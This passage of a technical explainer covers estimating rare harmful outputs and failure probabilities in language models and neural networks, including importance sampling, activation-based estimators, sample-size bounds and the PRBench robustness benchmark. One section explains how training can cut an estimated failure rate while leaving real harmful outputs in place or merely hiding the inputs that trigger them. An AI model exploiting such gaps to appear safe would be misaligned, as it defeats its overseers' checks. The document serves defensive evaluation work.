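Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts a model's activations to create a less safe version $q$, samples responses from that, and corrects for the change:

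$$\hat p(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\,y_i\text{ is harmful}\,]\;\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the real model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the less safe version once in five. About 100 of 500 responses from the less safe version are then harmful. If their average weight is 1/2,000, their weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would find no harmful response 95 percent of the time. The method estimated rates near one in 10,000 with 500 samples, but it can badly underestimate the rate if the real model fails in a way that the less safe version rarely does.

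Another approach extrapolates from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a formula for extreme values to the highest risks among 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest risk among up to 90,000. Its average absolute error on a logarithmic scale was 1.67, compared with 2.37 for a fitted log-normal distribution. The method assumes that the worst cases follow the same pattern as less severe ones, which wouldn't be true of a trojan.

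The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to predict neural networks' behaviour from their internal workings, has worked on a harder version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of estimator for how often small transformers output a particular token on inputs such as English text, Spanish text or hexadecimal strings.

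Two of the estimators search for inputs that make the token likely and then correct for the search, as in importance sampling. One chooses each input token independently, guided by gradients, and the other changes the input in a chain of small random steps. The remaining two extrapolate from the activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so that 1,000 inputs give a million artificial activations. The table shows average losses for two of the models, where lower is better.

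| Estimator | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Gaussian fit | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Recombined activations | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Search, independent tokens | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Search, random steps | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Both searches worked better than extrapolating, but neither was consistently better than the other. On hexadecimal strings in the second model, the search with random steps had a loss of 1.99, while the search with independent tokens had a loss of 6.80, barely better than the 8.05 for a constant guess. On some other inputs, the search with independent tokens did better.

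*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines how these estimators fail. The search often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. Estimates from recombined activations tend to be too high, because the parts aren't independent and activations have heavy tails. The paper proposes a staged estimator that, like Webb and colleagues' method, splits a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It also introduces a new scoring rule, because an underestimate can hide a failure while an overestimate mainly wastes effort.

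### Training against an estimate

The output of an estimator that worked on rare failures could be used as a term in the loss. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an estimated failure probability generalises adversarial training. With an estimator based on activations, training could make a failure less likely without finding an input that causes it.

Training can lower the estimated probability of a harmful output without lowering the real probability, as it can with an approximate propagation formula. Suppose a harmful output requires two internal conditions, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. An estimator that treats them as independent gives a failure probability of one in a million. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in 1,000. Training could therefore lower the estimate a thousandfold by making the failure depend on two such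 conditions instead of one, without preventing any harmful outputs. The same estimator might overestimate the risk before training and greatly underestimate it afterwards.

Estimators that search for inputs that cause failures have a similar weakness. Training lowers the estimate whether it removes a failure or only makes the inputs that cause it harder to find, so an estimate of zero doesn't distinguish between the two.

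A developer can check the trained model with a second estimator that makes different assumptions and was not used in training. That estimator is also difficult to check. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of severe responses for ten open models under a stated distribution of prompts. Its estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever both were feasible, but the paper makes no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer failures, where sampling could not confirm it.

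## Testing the model inside and outside its training uncertainty

Training can lower an estimated failure probability without lowering the real one, so a designer needs tests that are separate from training. Some should draw perturbations from the training distribution, to check that the network meets its tolerance under the conditions it was built for. Others should use perturbations from outside that distribution.

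### How many samples a bound needs

A network with failure probability $\rho$ passes $N$ independent random tests in a row with probability $(1-\rho)^N$. If $N$ is large enough that this probability is at most 5 percent, passing all $N$ tests gives 95 percent confidence that the network's failure probability is below $\rho$. This requires 59 tests when $\rho$ is 5 percent, 299 when it is 1 percent and 2,995 when it is 0.1 percent.

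A test that allows no failures rejects many good networks. The heater from the first section fails 2.3 percent of the time, within a tolerance of 5 percent, but it would get through 59 samples without a failure only 26 percent of the time. With 1,000 samples, the designer can allow up to 38 failures at the same confidence. The heater would have about 23 and would almost always pass. The designer has to fix the number of samples and the number of allowed failures in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the stated confidence wrong.

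A classifier has a separate failure probability for each image, so testing it takes more computation. Robustness benchmarks often draw 100 perturbations per image and check whether the network is right on at least 99. An image with a true failure probability of 2 percent passes that check 40 percent of the time. To show that 10,000 images each have a failure probability below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence that none of the 10,000 conclusions is wrong, a designer needs 1,215 draws per image without a failure. That is about four times as many as a test of a single image would need.

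### The scenario method

A count of failures doesn't show how close the safe outputs came to the limit. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, use a method that does. The designer chooses a family of simple shapes, such as balls, and runs the network on $N$ random inputs. An optimisation program then finds the shape that contains all $N$ outputs and stays as far as possible from the unsafe region. If $p$ numbers describe the shape, the optimisation is convex and

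$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\rho}\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+p\Big),$$

then the shape contains at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of all outputs, with confidence $1-\alpha$. If the whole shape lies in the safe set, the failure probability is at most $\rho$.

A ball in two dimensions needs three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. With a tolerance of 5 percent and a one-in-100,000 chance of a wrong certificate, the formula gives a sample size of 581. Anderson and Sojoudi used this many samples to certify a network that controls ten linked subsystems and randomly loses communication links. When they made the program favour small balls, it located the outputs more precisely, but the ball crossed into the unsafe region, so they could no longer certify the network as safe.

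For a single limit, the best shape is everything on the safe side of the worst sampled output, which becomes the bound. For a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the general theorem's formula then requires 25,026 samples, roughly twice the 11,508 required by the direct calculation with $(1-\rho)^N$.

Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits. For one with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, the certified margin was still positive on average when noise changed each pixel by up to 0.5, half the range from black to white. A worst-case method could guarantee safety only up to 0.024. An earlier probabilistic method, PROVEN, gave a margin of −6,872 at 0.5, which guarantees nothing. These are averages over ten images, with one randomly chosen wrong label for each, so the average could be positive even if the classifier often fails on one of the images.

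The comparison at low noise looks wrong. At a radius of 0.01, PROVEN's lower bound on the margin was 69, but the sampled margins were close to 37. A valid lower bound can't be that far above the real values, so the two methods were probably tested on different images or against different wrong labels.

The designer can't skip testing by applying the theorem to training itself. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, so setting $p$ to that number would require over two billion samples at a tolerance of 1 percent, and training isn't convex anyway. The designer has to finalize the network before drawing the test samples, which must be independent and come from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use. If the designer knows only that this distribution is one of a few candidates, Anderson and Sojoudi say a modified version of the theorem can cover them all.

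### Errors that random tests missed

In a simulation study from October 2026, Roy, Yoo and colleagues measured how much the worst error can exceed the largest error that random testing finds (*Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*). They trained networks that predict physical quantities such as pressure and flow and run partly on simulated optical hardware. The hardware has 32 settings, such as the alignment of a lens, and each can differ from its design value within a stated tolerance. The uncertainty set is therefore a box of possible devices, and the networks' ordinary inputs are exact.

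They trained 120 networks, using four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each network, they tried 1,000 random devices and also searched for one with a large error, both with and without gradients. In all 120 cases, the search found a device with a larger error than the worst random one, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71 (median 1.63). For 24 networks, they gave random sampling the same 16,256 evaluations as the search, and the search still found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as large.

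Random sampling and the search can give different results and both be correct. If none of 1,000 random devices is as bad as the one the search found, the probability of drawing such a device is at most 0.37 percent. A designer who tolerates failure on 1 percent of devices could accept that. But a real device keeps its settings permanently, so a bad one gives large errors whenever it is used, and a production fault could give a whole batch similar settings. For 11 networks that predicted the average pressure in a heat exchanger, no random device had an error above 1 percent, but the search found one that did.

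For many networks trained on imperfect hardware, the worst devices the search found had unusually sharp optics and almost perfect alignment, perhaps because the networks had adapted to blur. An engineer who tested only the most blurred and misaligned devices would have missed them. The search also took fairly little compute. For networks trained on random devices, taking 30 gradient steps from near the centre of the box was the strongest single method on three of the four tasks.

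Searching also helped in training. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned some networks on a mixture of random devices and devices found by a two-step gradient search. Of the six training methods, this one gave the lowest worst-found error in all 20 comparisons. It also did best under search methods not used in training. On average, the worst-found error of these networks was 13 to 44 percent lower, depending on the task, than that of networks fine-tuned on random devices alone.

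A search gives only a lower bound on the worst error. When Roy and colleagues tried to prove an upper bound over the full box, the bound they got was over 600 million times the largest error they had found. The tolerances were representative values, not measurements of a real product.

### When a bound carries over

Suppose a designer has tested a network under the distribution $r$, but real perturbations come from $q$. Let $F$ be the set of perturbations that cause a failure. If no perturbation is more than $M$ times as likely under $q$ as under $r$, then

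$$\mathbb{P}_q(F)=\int_F q(\delta)\,d\delta\ \le\ M\int_F r(\delta)\,d\delta=M\,\mathbb{P}_r(F).$$

The failure probability grows at most $M$-fold for any network. This bound is useful when the training distribution is a mixture. Suppose ten weather conditions each make up a tenth of the training distribution, and the overall failure probability is 0.5 percent. Then $M$ is at most 10, and the failure probability is at most 5 percent in any one of those conditions or any new mixture of them. If fog instead makes up 1 percent of the training distribution, the bound for a foggy site is 50 percent.

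The bound is useless for most changes in noise level. If Gaussian noise gets wider, the likelihood of very large errors grows by an unlimited factor, so $M$ is infinite. With many inputs, the bound is also useless when noise gets weaker, although weaker noise would usually do less harm. For example, if uniform noise on the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image has a range 10 percent narrower than in training, $M$ is more than $10^{140}$.

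For a constant offset added to Gaussian noise, the argument behind randomised smoothing gives a much better bound. If the offset has Euclidean length $d$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input, and the failure probability was $p$, it rises to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+d/\sigma\big).$$

For the heater's ageing sensor, $d/\sigma$ is 0.5 and the bound is 6.7 percent, which equals the failure probability calculated in the first section. In images, small offsets add up over the pixels, so with $\sigma=0.25$, brightening a small colour image by only 0.6 of a level on its 255-level scale gives the same $d/\sigma$.

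Estimating the effect of larger changes requires assumptions about the network. If a linear score has Gaussian noise and fails 1 percent of the time, the limit is 2.33 standard deviations away. Noise 1.5 times as wide reduces that distance to 1.55 standard deviations and raises the failure probability to 6 percent. Noise twice as wide raises it to 12 percent. Doubling the noise increases smaller failure probabilities by a larger factor, so one in a million becomes almost 1 percent. To stay at 1 percent under doubled noise, the network would need a failure probability of about 1.6 in a million under the original noise.

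Networks can perform much worse when tested with a source of error that their training omitted. Roy and colleagues trained one group of networks on random manufacturing errors, but always with perfect alignment and the other settings at their design values. On a task about flow in a closed cavity, these networks had errors of 0.7 to 1.6 percent under those conditions, but their average error rose to between 9 and 14 percent when the 32 settings varied at random within their tolerances. An ordinary random test was enough to reveal this problem because it included the source of error missing from training.

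### PRBench

PRBench is the largest comparison of how classifiers trained in different ways respond to random noise. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven image datasets, using 13 training methods and ten architectures, from a four-layer network with 1.1 million weights to a transformer with 307 million. On every dataset except MNIST, the training perturbations changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, a radius of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests used radii of 0.03, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12, so the largest was almost four times the training radius.

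The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. PR is the average over 100 random draws of uniform noise per image. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between training and test images in robustness to noise at a radius of 0.03. The last column gives the time for one pass through the training data.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.08 | PR, 0.1 | PR, 0.12 | Gap | Seconds |
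|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% | 6.24 | 3 |
| Noise training | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 82.32% | 70.48% | 4.83 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.00% | 98.67% | 87.75% | 78.62% | 68.27% | 3.90 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 97.01% | 95.46% | 11.69 | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% | 11.40 | 30 |
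| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 97.74% | 96.33% | 94.55% | 10.29 | 25 |
| MART | 82.26% | 46.94% | 99.56% | 97.40% | 95.92% | 93.93% | 6.84 | 22 |
| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 99.27% | 96.73% | 95.16% | 93.24% | 5.26 | 36 |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 97.61% | 96.29% | 94.54% | 8.05 | 36 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 97.86% | 96.54% | 94.72% | 7.28 | 27 |

PGD is the standard form of adversarial training. TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP add penalties for differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, then trains on it with the ordinary loss.

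All the methods do well at the training radius. At four times that radius, PR falls from 98.67 to 68.27 percent with CVaR training, but only from 99.63 to 94.85 percent with standard adversarial training. The drop with standard adversarial training is much smaller than the formula for a linear score predicts. If every image had the same failure probability of 0.37 percent at a radius of 0.03, the formula would give a failure rate of 24 percent at 0.12, but the observed rate is about 5 percent. A few fragile images probably account for most of the failures at low noise, and the rest have large margins. A failure rate averaged over images is therefore a poor predictor of failures under stronger noise.

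CVaR training was worse than simple noise training on accuracy and on PR at every radius, and took 20 times as long. This contradicts the result of Robey and colleagues, whose CVaR method beat noise training by nine points on their 99 percent criterion. Different settings may explain the conflict, since their method is sensitive to $\rho$.

Over 100 training passes, noise training took about 5 minutes, standard adversarial training 50 minutes, CVaR 1.7 hours and AT-PR 4.4 hours. Zhang and colleagues also tried filtering the training data, which cut the time for TRADES from 25 to 16 seconds per pass and roughly halved its gap.

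The gaps between training and test results seem to include all images, even those the network gets wrong without noise, because a network with a PR of 99.63 percent on test images can't do 11.4 points better on training images. If so, the adversarially trained network is right on about 95 percent of noisy training images and 84 percent of noisy test images, and most of the difference is ordinary overfitting.

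Zhang and colleagues explain the larger gaps with a theorem, but it is too loose to show that adversarial perturbations cause them. Their upper bound on the gap for adversarial training contains a term that more training data doesn't remove, because the loss changes less smoothly when the worst perturbation can jump from one place to another. But the term is still there at a perturbation radius of zero, where adversarial training is the same as ordinary training.

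### Strength matters more than shape

PRBench also tested whether networks trained on one kind of noise can handle another. The table shows PR for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12. Laplace noise is usually small but has heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

| Training | Uniform test noise | Gaussian test noise | Laplace test noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.07% | 30.60% | 29.79% |
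| Uniform noise | 70.48% | 49.32% | 48.09% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32% | 70.46% | 69.42% |
| Laplace noise | 84.40% | 66.42% | 65.16% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94.85% | 91.54% | 91.29% |

Training on the same type of noise used in testing gave no advantage. The network trained on Gaussian noise outperformed the uniform-trained network on uniform noise and the Laplace-trained network on Laplace noise.

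The differences between columns mostly reflect the strength of the noise. Gaussian noise at a radius of 0.08 gave nearly the same PR as uniform noise at 0.1. The two figures were 61.88 and 61.65 percent after ordinary training, 92.23 and 92.14 percent after Gaussian noise training, and 96.68 and 96.59 percent after adversarial training. This match would be expected if the benchmark draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the radius and clips it at the radius. Its standard deviation would then be 1.24 times that of uniform noise with the same radius, so Gaussian noise at 0.08 would be about as strong as uniform noise at 0.1. The sum of thousands of small independent changes is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each change, so the effect depends mainly on their variance.

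The same calculation probably explains why Gaussian noise training succeeded, since its training noise was stronger than the uniform noise. A designer who expected noise of 0.12 could train on that much noise, but PRBench kept the training noise within 0.03 and so didn't test this.

### Which images count

Zhang and colleagues calculate PR only from images the network classifies correctly without noise. They argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense, and they say Robey and colleagues' code may be inconsistent because it includes misclassified images.

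That argument doesn't justify leaving the images out. Robey and colleagues counted an image as a success only if the network gave the correct label, so a consistently wrong answer already counted as a failure. If misclassified images are left out, getting them wrong doesn't lower a network's PR. A classifier that recognised only one image, but always did so under noise, would have a PR of 100 percent. One of the papers that Zhang and colleagues quote says the robustness of a misclassified image should be zero, which supports counting it as a failure.

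Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all noisy images that a network gets right. This estimate leaves out images that the network gets wrong when clean but right under noise. The table below is a calculation from the benchmark's figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, not a result that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 72% | 58% | 45% |
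| Uniform noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| CVaR | 89% | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| KL-PGD | 87% | 86% | 85% | 83% |

At the training radius, uniform noise training now scores about 93 percent, compared with about 84 percent for standard adversarial training. At a radius of 0.12, it scores about 66 percent and adversarial training about 80 percent. Gaussian noise training beats adversarial training at 0.08 and 0.1 and matches it at 0.12, with a tenth of the training time. If the test noise is also Gaussian, adversarial training leads at 0.12, with about 77 percent compared with 66 percent.

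The result also depends on the data and the network. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied collection of small images, uniform noise training leads 84 to 68 percent at 0.03 but trails 18 to 61 percent at 0.12. With ViT-Base, a large transformer pretrained on other images, noise training leads on CIFAR-10 at both radii, though only 86 to 85 percent at 0.12. On ImageNet-50, even ordinary training beats adversarial training at 0.12, 70 to 59 percent. ImageNet-50 images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so random noise averages out more.

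Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve PR, because adversarial training improves it as a by-product. They call this a bold hypothesis and limit it to their own tests. The calculation supports the narrower claim that adversarial training better preserves correct answers under noise much stronger than the training noise, and is the only approach in the benchmark that protects against strong attacks. But it also lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. A designer who knows the noise level and faces no attacker would usually get more correct answers from noise training.

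### Attacks, other limits and natural changes

Resistance to random noise seldom carries over to attacks. A noise-trained ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, although Petersen and colleagues' noise-trained digit classifier withstood a weaker attack on 85 percent of images. Zhang and colleagues' Probabilistic Adversarial Training falls between noise training and adversarial training, with better PR than adversarial training but less resistance to attacks.

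A single attack can give a false impression of safety. The CVaR network in PRBench was right on 33 percent of images under a 20-step gradient attack, but on none under two stronger attacks. Its gradients probably misled the 20-step attack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped only from 49 percent under the 20-step attack to 46 percent under AutoAttack. Both attacks stayed within the radius used in training, so the comparison tests a new search method but not a new set of perturbations.

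A change in the shape of the set is a harder test. Suppose a classifier's margin is linear and no change of up to 8 levels per pixel can flip the label. An attacker limited by the Euclidean length of the change could concentrate it on the pixels with the largest weights. If all 3,072 weights are the same size, no change up to a length of 1.74 can flip the label. If a single pixel determines the score, that guarantee holds only up to a length of 0.03. Training against a per-pixel limit penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to make the classifier rely on fewer pixels. It may therefore reduce how well robustness to the per-pixel limit carries over to the Euclidean one.

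Natural changes such as fog, blur and lighting affect many pixels together, while all the noise in PRBench is independent from pixel to pixel. Brightening a small colour image by 10 levels moves every pixel in the same direction. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.12 changes individual pixels by more than 10 levels on average, but its component in the direction of uniform brightening has a standard deviation of only 0.07. The brightening has a length of 2.17 in that direction, or 31 standard deviations. No realistic number of noise samples would include anything like it, so a high PR under pixel noise is no evidence that a classifier can handle a change in lighting.

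The ResNet18 that performed well under uniform noise but poorly under motion blur was trained normally, so its results don't show how much noise training or adversarial training would have helped.

### A test procedure

The following procedure combines these tests.

1. Before training, set aside some inputs and at least one whole kind of perturbation, such as blur. Don't use them to choose settings.
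2. Fix the tolerance, the confidence level, the number of samples and the number of failures allowed. For a tolerance of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, either 299 samples with no failures or 1,000 with at most four will do.
3. Finish training, then test the network on fresh perturbations from the training distribution. Count inputs that it gets wrong without noise as failures. Report both the overall failure probability and the share of inputs that meet the tolerance individually.
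4. Repeat the test with noise 1.5 and 2 times as wide. A linear score at the 1 percent tolerance would fail 6 and 12 percent of the time, so a much steeper rise is a warning that the network has little margin.
5. Add errors that affect many inputs together, such as a constant sensor offset, a lighting change or a shared power fault. Report each separately.
6. Search for the worst perturbation with several methods, including one that training didn't use and one that doesn't need gradients. Start some searches near the centre of the uncertainty set and others at its edges. Treat the largest error found as a lower bound on the worst case.
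7. Run the set-aside perturbations last. If the results lead to changes in the network, those perturbations have become part of its training, and the next version needs a new set.
8. Record the perturbations that the network meets in use. If they become wider, shift or start to occur together in ways the tests didn't cover, estimate the failure probability again from the new records.
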